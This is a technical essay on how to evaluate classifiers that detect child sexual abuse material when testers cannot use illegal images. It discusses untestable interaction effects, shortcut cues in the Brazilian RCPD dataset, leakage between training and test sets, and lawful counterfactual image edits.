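Here $b_0$ is the average score on ordinary photographs of adults. The score rises by $b_1$ if the person is a child and the picture is not sexual, and by $b_2$ if the picture is sexual and the person is an adult. The last term, $b_3$, is the interaction, meaning whatever the combination adds beyond the two separate effects. The three lawful cells give three equations:

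$$f(0,0) = b_0, \qquad f(1,0) = b_0 + b_1, \qquad f(0,1) = b_0 + b_2$$

The scores for the three lawful cells do not contain $b_3$, because the product $as$ is zero in each of those cells. The coefficient appears only in the score for the empty cell, $f(1,1) = b_0 + b_1 + b_2 + b_3$, so any value of $b_3$ fits the lawful results equally well. Testing a million pictures per lawful cell instead of a thousand gives better estimates of $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ but no information about $b_3$.

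Two invented classifiers show how much this matters:

| Images | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, not sexual | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Child, not sexual | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Adult, sexual | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Child, sexual (the empty cell) | 0.13 | 0.95 |

For both classifiers, $b_0$ is 0.02, $b_1$ is 0.03 and $b_2$ is 0.08. If the effects add up, the average score in the empty cell should be 0.13. That is correct for classifier A, whose interaction is zero, but classifier B has an interaction of 0.82, so its average score there is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, B would probably flag most CSAM and A would flag hardly any, yet both have the same average scores on every lawful test.

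A CSAM classifier should give low scores to family photographs and to adult pornography, and a high score only when a child and sexual content occur together. This means the two features should have a large interaction in its scores. If a tester assumes no interaction, good results on the lawful images predict that the classifier will fail on CSAM, because adding low scores together gives only another fairly low score. A tester who instead assumes a large interaction is assuming what the test was meant to find out.

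"No interaction" could also mean that the effects multiply the odds (the score divided by one minus the score) instead of adding to the score. In that case, the predicted score for the empty cell, based on the same three results, is 0.22. Testing the lawful cells can't establish which version is right, and both predictions are far from 0.95.

### Two detectors joined by "and"

A developer can reply that the classifier doesn't have to learn the combination, because the system can use one detector for children and another for sexual content, and flag a picture only if both give a positive result. The Polish researchers planned their system this way, and Laranjeira and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the vast majority of recent methods divide the problem into age estimation and pornography classification. Developers can test each detector on lawful pictures, and a fixed rule then combines the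 two results.

Call the child detector's recall $r_1$ and the sexual-content detector's recall $r_2$. The recall $r$ of the joined system then lies between two limits:

$$\max(0,\; r_1 + r_2 - 1) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min(r_1, r_2)$$

If the child detector's recall is 0.94 and the other detector's is 0.90, they miss 6 and 10 out of 100 target images respectively. If they miss different images, the system misses 16 and its recall is 84%. If the 6 are all among the 10, the system misses only 10 and its recall is 90%. Its recall is 84.6% if the errors are independent. A police unit would probably be pleased with any of these results.

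The limits hold however the errors overlap, but only if the developer measured both recalls on the target images. The numbers in the example are close to those Laranjeira and colleagues give for two existing detectors, but neither of their figures is a recall on CSAM. One is a child detector's 94% accuracy on a public collection of ordinary faces. The other is "over 90%", for Yahoo's pornography classifier on the nude and sexual images in RCPD, the Brazilian police collection, and those images include pictures of adults.

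Lawful images leave a gap in the testing of each detector. A developer without a custodian can test the child detector only on children in non-sexual pictures, and the sexual-content detector only on adults. Either might perform differently on CSAM. Laranjeira and colleagues (2026) cite a study by Tabone and others in which a body-part detector trained on adults had a recall of 91% for one type of body part on adults, but below 65% on children.

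Macedo Neto (2019), in *CSAM Detection based on Age Estimation From Faces*, joined the child detector and Yahoo's classifier with an "and" and tested them on RCPD. The results make it possible to compare the limits with a measured joint recall. (The counts in the first two rows follow from the accuracy and precision in the thesis.)

| Task | Images counted as positive | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a child | 1,065 that show a child's face | 72.3% |
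| Detecting nudity or sexual activity | 1,119, of children or adults | 95.2% |
| Detecting CSAM, with both detectors | 836 | 63.6% |

Putting 72.3% and 95.2% into the formula gives a joint recall between 67.5% and 72.3%, but the actual figure is 63.6%. The range is wrong because the recalls put into the formula came from two different sets of images, neither of which was the 836 target images. The first set left out children whose faces were not visible, and the second included adult pornography.

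The published figures also show roughly how each detector did on the target images. Yahoo's classifier missed 54 of the 1,119 nude or sexual images, so even if all 54 were CSAM, its recall on CSAM was at least 93.5%. The system found 532 CSAM images, and the child detector could have recognised a child in at most 54 more, so the child detector's recall on CSAM was between 63.6% and 70.1%.

The pornography classifier worked about as well on CSAM as the general figure suggested, but the child detector did much worse than its 94% on ordinary faces. With the body-part detector, the half that detects sexual content failed on children. A developer with only lawful pictures could not have known which half would fail.

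### Children without visible faces

The child detector falls short partly because it estimates age from faces. In 172 of the 836 CSAM images in RCPD, no child's face is visible. Even if it never misjudges an age, a system like this can find at most the other 664 images, or 79.4%, unless it mistakes something else for a child's face. Laranjeira and colleagues warned in 2022 that the automatic methods then available would miss these children.

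RCPD also contains 402 pictures of children that its rule does not count as CSAM, and all but one show a child's face. A tester who had only those 402 pictures would have concluded that hidden faces hardly matter. The contrast may partly reflect how the police chose the images, so the share of hidden faces could differ in another collection. But a tester with three cells can't measure that share.

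Some developers still use the same design. In *Cribado de CSAM basado en visión artificial*, Morais, Fidalgo and colleagues (2026) describe a screening system that flags a picture if it contains a face that seems to belong to someone under 20 and the pornography detector gives a probability above 0.6. If the system finds no face, it labels the picture "Not CSAM", whatever the pornography detector's score. Morais and colleagues acknowledge that this rule could let real CSAM through. They say deployed systems should not allow this risk, and suggest that a later version could set such pictures aside for a person to inspect.

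Morais and colleagues had no CSAM to test on, so they could measure only false positives. Their system flagged 452 (0.3%) of the 150,646 pictures in a collection made for recognising sexual activity. That rate is low for difficult material, but they say all their adjustments aimed to reduce false positives. Such adjustments often lower recall as well, and they could not have measured that without CSAM.

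Ernesto and colleagues avoid a strict "and". When their software finds no face, it replaces the age information with zeros and the small final program relies on the other features, so the system can still flag a child whose face is hidden. But the program might also learn to treat a missing face as a sign of abuse, because almost all the RCPD pictures that show people but no faces contain nudity or sexual activity, and most of those are CSAM. This shortcut would improve its score on RCPD but might cause false alarms on harmless pictures of people seen from behind.

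### Lawful tests can refute a classifier

Anyone allowed to run the finished program could check for that shortcut with lawful photographs. If the program flagged many ordinary pictures of people walking away from the camera, the tester would have found a fault.

The same is true of beach photographs. If a classifier flags 200 of 1,000 ordinary pictures of families at the beach, its false-positive rate on such pictures is about 20%, however well it detects CSAM. A platform that scans family albums could reject it on this evidence alone. But if the classifier flags none of the 1,000, this shows only that it passes a test that the almost useless Classifier A in the earlier example would also pass.

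In the charts that the police officer studied, Ernesto and colleagues' nudity model placed girls in swimwear close to adult pornography and boys in swimwear further away. The charts describe one part of the system, not its final decisions, so they are a reason to suspect false alarms but not proof of them. A tester could check with a more specific beach test that compares the false-positive rates for lawful beach pictures of girls and of boys.

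Claims about recall are harder to refute with tests on the lawful parts. Kireev and colleagues attribute the misses of Amazon's face-based service to hidden or partly visible faces. A police force considering such a service for an "and" system should take these misses as a serious warning, but the share of children the service misses in ordinary web pictures is not the share it would miss in CSAM.

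Knowing how a system works can sometimes replace a test on illegal images. The system described by Morais and colleagues has a rule that labels every picture in which it detects no face "Not CSAM", so its recall on CSAM with no detected face is zero. This reasoning works only for a rule that someone can read, so it doesn't help with a single neural network trained on whole images. It also can't show how well the system does on the pictures that the rule lets through.

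### Harmless combinations

Testers can't fill the empty cell with lawful pictures, but they can test whether their method of predicting it works elsewhere. When Creţu and colleagues studied image generators, they used "child wearing glasses" as a lawful substitute for CSAM. Like CSAM, it combines the concept of a child with a second concept that also occurs with adults.

A tester could adapt the idea to classifiers by joining a child detector to a glasses detector. The tester would measure both on adults with glasses, adults without glasses and children without glasses, then use the results to predict how many children with glasses the joined system will find. Pictures of children with glasses are legal, so the tester could check the prediction. If it was badly wrong, the tester would have little reason to trust the same method for CSAM.

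A correct prediction would be weaker evidence, because glasses are an easy case. They look much the same on a child as on an adult, they rarely hide the whole face, and people seldom disagree about whether someone is wearing them. Sexual content is much harder to define, which is one reason Creţu and colleagues chose to filter pictures of children, rather than sexual pictures, out of a generator's training data.

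Researchers who study unfamiliar combinations state their assumptions. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds. The classifier may be tested on a combination missing from its training data, but never on a new kind of bird or background. The paper also assumes that pictures with a given combination look the same in training and in testing, and that only the frequency of each combination changes.

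Researchers working with birds can test how well a method handles the missing combination. With CSAM, they have good reason to doubt that the second feature stays the same when the first one changes. The body-part detector's fall in recall suggests that sexual content involving a child may not look like adult pornography with a younger person in it.

Success on one pair of features also doesn't reliably predict success on another. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested many pairs across several collections of images and found some much harder than others. Almost no model handled unfamiliar combinations of shape and size in any collection that included both. The researchers speculate that the two may be intrinsically harder to separate because one affects the other. Age and sexual content could well be such a pair, while age and glasses probably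 are not.

Testing several harmless pairs would therefore be better, including some in which the second feature looks different on a child, such as riding a bicycle. The errors across these pairs would roughly show how unreliable the predictions are, though the error for CSAM could still be larger than any of them. Even after ten good predictions, a tester would have had no warning of the hidden faces in RCPD, because neither glasses nor a bicycle makes a child's face much less likely to be visible.

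## Do scores on seized images reflect abuse, or nudity and scene?

A police force that runs a classifier on its own files can measure how well it works on real CSAM, which other testers have to guess. But a good score doesn't show which features of the images the classifier relied on. If most pictures of naked people in the collection are CSAM, a classifier can do well by detecting nudity and ignoring age. Ernesto and colleagues tested a combination of seven models on RCPD, the Brazilian police collection, and published enough figures to check how much of their score nudity could explain.

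### Seven models and one decision

The nudity detector is strict and also flags some non-pornographic pictures with a lot of bare skin. One model detects objects, one detects body poses, and two recognise scenes, including the room model that Coelho and colleagues built for police use. Another estimates age and gender from the face that looks youngest, because one child is enough to make a sexual picture CSAM. The last is a formula that calculates skin tone from the colour of the face.

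Except for the skin-tone formula, each model gives the final program the long series of numbers from which it would normally work out an answer such as "nude" or "bedroom", rather than the answer itself. The final program, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left. It learns from labelled RCPD images which numbers are associated with CSAM, and it can use any information in those numbers, including information unrelated to a model's name.

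In five-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the images into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until each part has been scored. With all seven models and compressed features, the average balanced accuracy was 90.0%, and the five scores ranged from 88.3% to 91.4%. On the fixed splits, the best combination used six of the models and scored 91.9% on the validation images and 87.0% on the test images. All seven together scored 84.5% on the test images.

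The table shows how well each model's features did alone on the validation images. The last column gives average SHAP values from the cross-validation. These values estimate how far each model's features moved the combined system's decisions in either direction.

| Features | Balanced accuracy alone, original | Balanced accuracy alone, compressed | Influence in the combined system, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
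| Nudity | 87.1% | 90.5% | 0.610 |
| Scene (police-oriented room model) | 81.9% | 85.7% | 0.221 |
| Objects | 83.6% | 82.9% | 0.035 |
| Pose | 82.7% | 82.3% | 0.028 |
| Scene (general model) | 77.8% | 75.3% | 0.023 |
| Age and gender | 59.4% | 52.1% | 0.115 |
| Skin tone | 52.2% | 50.2% | 0.005 |

Nudity features alone came within 1.4 percentage points of the best combination and accounted for nearly 60% of the total influence. Age and gender features alone did little better than guessing. These figures suggest that the system mainly detects nudity and relies less on the scene.

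The influence values are only a rough guide. The room model's value was 0.070 before compression and 0.221 after, although the whole system was almost equally accurate in both cases. In the version trained on the fixed splits, age and gender had more influence than the room model. When several models carry overlapping information, the final program can take it from any of them. Pose and objects therefore have little influence in the combined system, even though each scores above 82% alone. Age can have more influence than its accuracy alone would suggest, because it is most useful for deciding whether a picture already identified as sexual shows a child.

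### What a nudity detector would score

The composition of RCPD helps to explain these scores. It contains 836 CSAM images, 286 of adult pornography, 508 ordinary pictures of people and 508 pictures without people. (Laranjeira and colleagues count 285 pornographic images, which makes no practical difference.)

A program that detected nudity and sexual activity perfectly but ignored age would find all 836 CSAM images in RCPD, because the dataset's label rule requires nudity or sexual activity. It would also flag all 286 pornographic images, but none of the other 1,016 negatives. Its recall would be 100%, its specificity 78.0% (1,016 of 1,302), and its balanced accuracy 89.0%.

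The same calculation works for any cue that every CSAM image in the collection has. If $q$ is the share of negatives that also have the cue, a perfect detector of that cue scores

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1 + (1-q)}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

The choice of negatives therefore determines how well a shortcut scores. The next table applies the formula to three cues. Its figures for children use the 402 pictures of children in RCPD that don't count as CSAM under the rule.

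| What the program detects | All RCPD negatives | Negatives with people | Adult pornography only | Ordinary pictures of children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Children | 84.6% | 74.7% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Nudity or sexual activity | 89.0% | 82.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

These results hold only if the program always identifies its cue correctly, none of the ordinary pictures contains nudity, and no child appears in the adult pornography. A real nudity detector would do worse. If it also flagged a fifth of the 508 ordinary pictures of people, perhaps because of swimwear, its score on the full set would fall to about 85%.

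A program that only detects people gets 69.5%, because 508 of the negatives show nobody. Those negatives probably helped the pose and object models, which both detect people. The officer who examined Ernesto and colleagues' charts found that pictures without people formed a separate group in the pose and nudity features. Caetano and colleagues left those pictures out, and their classifier based on body poses reached 64.4% accuracy. They also used a different pose model and a different final program, so leaving out the easy negatives may not explain the whole drop from 82.3%.

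A perfect child detector would score 84.6% on RCPD, so the 52.1% for age and gender doesn't mean that age is unimportant there. Most of the shortfall must come from the features or from how the final program used them. The age model needs a visible face, and the officer noticed that its features did not group people consistently by age or gender.

Because of the mix of images in RCPD, a classifier can score lower for considering age. A perfect nudity detector would reach 86.6% accuracy on the full set. Ernesto and colleagues report 79.8% for the 2018 system that RCPD's creators tested on it, which combined a pornography classifier with an age model. A developer who wanted only the highest score might do better to drop the age model and improve the nudity detector, but the resulting system would be useless for telling CSAM from legal pornography.

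### Does the combined system separate CSAM from pornography?

The nudity features scored 90.5%, slightly above the 89.0% that perfect nudity detection would give. The difference could be chance, since the margin of error is about three percentage points either way if the validation set was about as large as the test set. The features may also capture more than the amount of nudity, because the officer saw groups that differed by gender, level of nudity and whether the picture was pornography. A nudity detector would score near 89%, but a program that uses other cues could too.

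Precision is better evidence. A perfect nudity detector would flag 1,122 images in RCPD, of which 836 are CSAM, giving it a precision of 74.5%. The combined system's precision on the test images was 82.9%. With a recall of 84.0%, this implies that it found 131 of the 156 CSAM images and wrongly flagged 27 of the other 272.

If adult pornography is as common in the test set as in RCPD overall, the test set contains about 60 pornographic images. Even if all 27 false alarms were pornography, the system flagged only 45% of these images, compared with 84% of the CSAM. The researchers balanced the splits by the CSAM label and not by type of negative, so the number of pornographic images could easily be as low as 48. The upper limit would then be 56%, which is still far below 84%, so the combined system isn't only a nudity detector.

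How the system tells the two apart is less clear. It may use apparent age, but professional pornography also often has better lighting and different rooms from pictures taken with a phone at home. A system could use these differences to clear the professional pictures without learning anything about children. Testers could check for this by including legal adult pornography taken in ordinary homes with ordinary cameras. If the false-positive rate is much higher on these pictures than on studio pornography, the system is probably relying on style or setting.

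### Count each kind of negative separately

Custodians could answer much of this question by publishing separate false-positive rates for each kind of harmless or legal image instead of one overall rate. For RCPD, the kinds would be adult pornography, ordinary pictures of children, ordinary pictures of adults and pictures without people. The perfect nudity detector wrongly flags all of the adult pornography and nothing in the other three groups. Separate rates would make this fault obvious, whereas the overall rate of 22% might seem tolerable for sorting files.

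Testers should report the worst of these rates beside the average. They can then calculate balanced accuracy from recall and the specificity on the worst group, which gives the nudity detector 50%. Adding more landscapes to the test set doesn't raise this figure.

Caetano and colleagues report that a 2011 study by Ulges and Stahl helped establish adult pornography as the hardest category to distinguish from CSAM. The study tested on CSAM, adult pornography and ordinary web pictures. If adult pornography were the only negative category in a test, a program that flags every child would get a perfect score, then flag every family photograph with a child in it. Testers therefore need both adult pornography and innocent pictures of children as hard negatives, preferably in similar numbers. Laranjeira and colleagues recommended in 2022 that RCPD's creators balance it better in this way.

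The Brazilian police could report the separate rates without opening an image, because the annotations already record age and nudity. The main difficulty is the small sample. If the system flagged 27 of 60 pornographic images, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Cross-validation over the whole collection would use all 286 pornographic images and reduce the margin to about six points.

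### What the scene features detect

Coelho and colleagues tested how well scene features alone could pick out CSAM. They gave their room model five CSAM images and five others from RCPD as references, then had it label 30 more, 15 of each kind. Over 10,000 repetitions with different images, accuracy was 65.4%. Ernesto and colleagues list the recall as 91.0%.

Each repetition used equal numbers of the two kinds of image, so accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. Specificity must therefore have been about 39.8%, so the model wrongly flagged about 60% of the other images.

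Coelho and colleagues think nudity or partial nudity probably caused these false alarms. But adult pornography makes up only 22% of the negatives, so it can't account for most of the false alarms. Pictures that show people make up 61%, very close to the share the model flagged. A program that flagged every picture with a person in it would have scored 69.5% on this test, better than the room model. The match could be a coincidence, but the result provides little evidence that the model recognised anything about the rooms that is associated with abuse.

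On another police collection of 4,592 images, the model sorted images into six categories with 50.8% accuracy. It mixed up CSAM, suspected CSAM and pornography, and often put ordinary pictures of people into one of those three. When the researchers merged the remaining categories into "not CSAM", balanced accuracy was 53.4%. It isn't clear whether they still counted suspected CSAM as a separate class. If they did, the model learned something useful, since guessing among three classes would get 33%. Otherwise, it barely beat the 50% expected from guessing between two.

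The same room model's features did much better in Ernesto and colleagues' study, where the final program could learn from hundreds of labelled images instead of ten. Their 85.7% is well above what detecting people would achieve. But the model processes the whole picture, so its features can include skin, clothing and the size of the person in the frame. The officer found groups of beaches, bedrooms and green outdoor areas in these features, and a group of close-ups that showed little of the surroundings. The term "scene features" describes what the model learned to recognise, but things other than the scene may also affect the score.

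Caetano and colleagues' scene graphs have a similar problem. A classifier that used only these graphs reached 74.5% accuracy on the RCPD images that contain people. But the relation "wearing" was much less common in the graphs of CSAM images, and the researchers suggest that this reflects less clothing. A classifier could therefore use the graphs to detect nudity indirectly, and an auditor who saw only that the system relied on "objects and relations" would miss this.

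### Skin tone and gender

RCPD consists mostly of pictures of light-skinned children, but the most common victims in Brazilian reports of sexual abuse and exploitation are black and brown girls aged 8 to 14. Forensic experts explained the difference to Laranjeira and colleagues by saying that most of the CSAM Brazilian police seize seems to come from abroad. RCPD may therefore be a reasonably good sample of what Brazilian police find on devices but a poor sample of Brazilian victims.

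The skin-tone value, a single number calculated from the face, had almost no influence in the combined system's final program. The system could still work less well for some groups. For example, the nudity detector could miss more images of dark-skinned children, and the skin-tone value would have no influence on that error. The police would have to compare recall between groups to find out whether the system works equally well for everyone.

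The test set has too few images for this comparison. If a tenth of its CSAM images showed dark-skinned children, there would be about 16. A recall of 84% on 16 images has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points, so even a serious difference could go unnoticed. *Child Sexual Abuse Datasets*, a systematic review by several of the Brazilian researchers, finds that work in this field concentrates on model performance and neglects the diversity and documentation of the data. A custodian with too few images of some group should at least publish the number, so that readers don't assume the classifier works well on that group.

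A child's gender could affect both false alarms and missed images. The swimwear pictures in the officer's charts suggest more false alarms for girls. If the final program learned that sexual images usually show girls, it might miss more images of boys. The RCPD annotations include apparent gender, so the police could report recall separately for girls and boys.

### The same child in training and test

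A score can also be too high because images from one series are in both the training and test sets. If researchers assign images to these sets at random, this happens to most series.

Suppose each image has a 20% chance of going into the test set, as in Ernesto and colleagues' split, and a series has five images. For any one of them in the test set, the chance that the other four are also there is $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. So in almost every case, the researchers have already used at least one image from the same series to train the system or to choose between versions of it.

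The effect on recall could be substantial. Imagine that 30% of the CSAM images in a test show children who also appear in the training images, and that the classifier finds 98% of these but only 78% of the rest. Its measured recall is 84%, the same as the combined system's. Police who used it on images of children it had never seen should expect 78%. (These percentages are invented, and nobody has published the share for RCPD.)

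Some evidence suggests that face recognition did not help Ernesto and colleagues' system much. The age and gender model was the one that grouped pictures of the same person, so its features are the most likely to recognise a child from training. Those features alone scored only 52.1% on the validation images after compression. They should have scored higher if recognising faces had been an easy way to get the right answer. One possible reason they didn't is that RCPD may contain both CSAM and ordinary pictures of the same child, so recognising the child would not be enough to determine the label. But this result is little evidence about rooms and cameras, which the system could recognise from the scene, object or nudity features.

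Splitting by victim or series prevents most of this. The custodian gives every image a group number and assigns each whole group to the training, validation or test set. Case files may link images of one victim, and software can suggest further links from faces or backgrounds for an officer to confirm. Removing near-duplicates is not enough, because two pictures of one child in one room can have different hashes. If the same offender photographed several children in one house, the custodian should put those pictures in one group too.

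The custodian can then train and test the same system twice, once with a random split and once with a grouped one. The difference between the two scores estimates how much recognition contributed. This comparison is best repeated with several splits of each kind, because moving one large series can noticeably change the result in a collection as small as RCPD. The margin of error should reflect the number of series rather than images, since 156 images from 40 series contain much less independent evidence than 156 unrelated ones.

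### When is the room a fair clue?

The surroundings in a picture are sometimes legitimate evidence. Police employees interviewed by Kloess and colleagues said that rooms and objects helped them with doubtful pictures, for example when toys suggested that a child lived there. Such clues could help with the 172 CSAM images in RCPD in which no child's face is visible. The surroundings can also help to clear innocent pictures. Caetano and colleagues describe one in which two people stood or sat close together in ambiguous poses, but the scene graph listed a pizza, a cup and people wearing shirts.

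Scene graphs correctly classified 350 images that the pose classifier got wrong, 213 of which were not CSAM. The pose classifier correctly classified 175 images that the scene graphs got wrong, 109 of which were CSAM. A system that ignored the surroundings would lose useful information.

Many of the correlations in RCPD may have more to do with children than with abuse. Laranjeira and colleagues found that teddy bears and most kinds of residential room were more common in CSAM than chance would predict. But about 68% of the RCPD pictures that show a child are CSAM, compared with 39% of the whole collection. Anything that usually appears near children will therefore predict CSAM in RCPD, even if it is equally common in innocent pictures of them. On a family's phone, nearly every teddy bear is in an innocent picture, and Laranjeira and colleagues accept that the link with teddy bears might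 weaken if RCPD had a better balance of ordinary pictures of children.

An RCPD label depends only on age and on nudity or sexual activity, so once those are known, the room adds no information about the correct label. If scene features improve a score on RCPD, they compensate for mistakes about age or nudity, or exploit the way the police assembled the collection. Where police label images partly by context, the room can be relevant to the correct label.

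To distinguish reasonable use from over-reliance, a tester can compare images that have the same age group and level of nudity but different surroundings. Two invented classifiers illustrate the comparison:

| Images that the classifier flags | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM in a home | 88% | 86% |
| CSAM elsewhere | 55% | 81% |
| Ordinary pictures of children in a home | 14% | 3% |
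| Ordinary pictures of children elsewhere | 1% | 2% |

If 90% of the CSAM in a test set and 10% of the ordinary pictures come from homes, classifiers C and D perform almost the same overall. C has a recall of 84.7% and a false-positive rate of 2.3%, while D has 85.5% and 2.1%. Both may use the room as a cue, but C relies on it so heavily that it misses nearly half of the CSAM from other places and flags one in seven ordinary pictures of children at home.

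A gap between homes and other places does not by itself prove that a classifier relies on the room, because people in outdoor pictures may be smaller or partly hidden. The tester can also match the images on these features or, where the law allows, edit only the background. Checking both rows of negatives helps too. If the classifier has lower recall outside homes but no extra false alarms inside them, difficult images are a more likely explanation than reliance on the room.

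The Brazilian police already have a small set suitable for a first comparison. Coelho and colleagues' 374 room-labelled images come from the collection of 4,592, which had labels for CSAM, pornography and ordinary pictures of people. The police could run a finished classifier on those images without anyone having to label or look at them again. With so few images, the results could probably reveal only a large difference, such as one between bedrooms and all other rooms.

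## What can edited images show about the concepts a classifier uses?

Editing images helps test whether a classifier responds to a particular object, such as a bed. If two pictures are identical except that one has a bed where the other has a desk, any difference in score must come from what the edit changed. Anyone who can run the classifier can make this comparison with lawful photographs. Police can also compare the classifier's results on images taken in homes and elsewhere, but that leaves more doubt because homes differ from other places in more than their furniture.

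### Changing one cue at a time

The tester first writes down a suspected cue, such as the bed that seems to have misled the Polish model. They take a lawful photograph that contains it, such as a bedroom with nobody in it, and change only the bed. This is called a counterfactual edit. After checking the edit, they run the classifier on both versions and compare the scores, then repeat the test with many other rooms.

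Let $f(x_i)$ be the score of the $i$-th original picture and $f(x_i')$ the score of its edited version. The average score change over $n$ pairs is

$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i') - f(x_i)\big)$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the classifier flags one version and not the other. The two measures can give different results because a cue may move every score a little without changing any decision, or leave most scores unchanged but change a few decisions.

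In the invented example below, the tester replaces the bed with a desk in six pictures of bedrooms. The middle column shows a null edit, in which the same editing program processes the picture with instructions to change nothing.

| Bedroom | Original | Null edit | Desk instead of bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
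| 5 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The edited images score 0.10 lower on average than the originals. The editing program itself raised scores by 0.02 on average, so it is fairer to compare them with the null edits, which gives a drop of 0.12. With only six rooms, the margin of error is about 0.07 either way. At a threshold of 0.5, only bedroom 3 flips, a rate of 17%. With the same scores and a threshold of 0.4, bedroom 5 also flips, which doubles the rate.

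These results would show that replacing the bed with a desk changes the score, but the desk might be lowering the score instead of the bed raising it. The tester can check by replacing the bed with a sofa or a table, and by adding a bed to rooms that had none.

### Edits that stay within the law

Testers may edit only wholly non-sexual images. Changing someone's age in a sexual image, or adding sexual content to a picture of a child, would create illegal material and is never part of a test. In Britain, for example, a realistic edit of this kind would count as a pseudo-photograph.

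Testers can still change the background, lighting, objects, image quality or apparent age. For example, they could recompress a sharp photograph to see whether the classifier treats poor quality as suspicious. They could also make a clothed adult at a desk look younger. If the younger version scored much higher, the classifier might raise many false alarms on family albums.

Image generators sometimes add content the user didn't request, so they are a poor choice for editing pictures of children. Brightness changes, blurring and recompression are safer because they cannot add new content. Using pictures of empty rooms avoids the problem because there are no children in them.

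Because of the legal limit, the method measures single cues in harmless pictures. It cannot measure how the classifier treats a child and sexual content together, and it may miss a cue that matters only when both are present. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built test models that illustrate this problem. One detects birds but gives its full score only if the bird is on a beach. Without a bird, it returns a low random score whatever the background. Someone who edited beaches into pictures without birds would find no effect and wrongly conclude that the model ignores beaches.

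A CSAM classifier might similarly react to a bed only when the picture already looks sexual. So if editing the bed in pictures of empty bedrooms clearly changes the classifier's output, that is evidence that it uses the bed, but finding no change is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

Very low scores can also hide an effect. If an edit raises a score from 0.0001 to 0.001, the change is only 0.0009, but the odds have increased about tenfold. Testers can make such changes visible by comparing log-odds:

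$$\operatorname{logit} f(x) = \ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}$$

They need the exact scores for this. A vendor whose software returns only "flagged" or "not flagged" makes the calculation impossible.

### When the edit changes more than the cue

Editing programs have also learned shortcuts. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes an edit that made a man look old and also gave him glasses under one text prompt but not under another. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that an earlier method for making faces older put dark patches on some women's chins, because the older men in its data often had beards. If a classifier's score changed after such an edit, the tester could not tell whether age, glasses or the patches had caused the change.

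Someone therefore has to check the edits. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), researchers changed the apparent sex of people in face photographs, then filtered the results using guidelines based on ten attributes. The guidelines covered whether the intended features had changed and whether the rest of the face had stayed the same.

Software can do part of this work. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) uses one program to outline the object and another to count the changed pixels. It accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did. The second limit is loose for a room test, since almost 30% of the rest of the image could change along with the bed.

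The checks discard many edits. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed small objects from photographs and kept 35.5% of the candidates from one collection and 41.1% from another. In a manual check of 141 random examples, the edit and its description were correct in 87.9%. The filter also rejected any edit that changed more than a fifth of the picture. A bed often fills more than that, so a tester who copied the filter would lose many of the pairs they needed.

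A null edit, in which the editing program reconstructs an image without changing it, shows how much the program's own traces affect the scores. In a medical example, *PRISM* (2025) reports that null edits left a classifier's outputs almost unchanged. But reconstructing an image may leave fewer traces than repainting a large area of it. A better test adds a second control by using the same program to replace an object of similar size that should not matter, such as a wardrobe. If replacing the wardrobe changes the score as much as replacing the bed, the test gives no evidence that the classifier responds to beds in particular.

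Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, avoided image generators because these could introduce biases of their own. They shifted colours, changed brightness, blurred backgrounds and put black boxes over objects, and a study with human viewers confirmed that these changes did not affect how people judged gender. Covering 10% of the objects or slightly blurring the background changed the measured gender bias of some models by up to 175%, while lighting had little effect. (These percentages are relative to the original bias, so a small bias can produce a large figure.)

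Simple edits, such as covering an object with a black box, are easy to control but can look strange, and a classifier may react to the box instead of the object's absence. Edits made with a generative model look more natural but are harder to control. A result is more convincing if it appears with both kinds of edit.

Unrealistic combinations of subject and background also reduce accuracy. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image editor to put 33 kinds of animal and object into 20 backgrounds each. The accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, fell by 24 percentage points on average. The drop was more than 50 points for some kinds and almost nothing for others.

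A fall in accuracy does not prove that the model relied on the old background. Agarwal and colleagues also examined an existing benchmark that sorts animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set meant to show unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but the share of errors they traced to the background was almost the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. In most of the other errors, CLIP confused similar animals.

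An unchanged score can also mislead, because the classifier may use the removed object along with other cues. Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. It may still recognise the car without the headlights because the other parts are enough. Similarly, a classifier may recognise a bedroom from pillows and curtains after the bed is removed. Testers can check for this by removing the cues one at a time and then together.

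### An agent that looks for cues

A tester can check only the cues they think of. Li and colleagues built an automated agent that both proposes and tests cues. A language model examines the highest-scoring pictures, suggests a cue, and generates or edits images to test it. It then writes descriptions of new pictures with and without the cue, uses an image generator to produce the pictures, and checks whether the scores differ as predicted. If they don't, the agent revises the hypothesis and tries again, usually stopping after two to four rounds.

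The researchers tested the agent's answers on 130 models into which they had built a known cue. Its descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from an earlier agent that did not check its own conclusions. Tests on two widely used models also suggested that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that a detector for self-driving cars recognises pedestrians partly by crosswalks.

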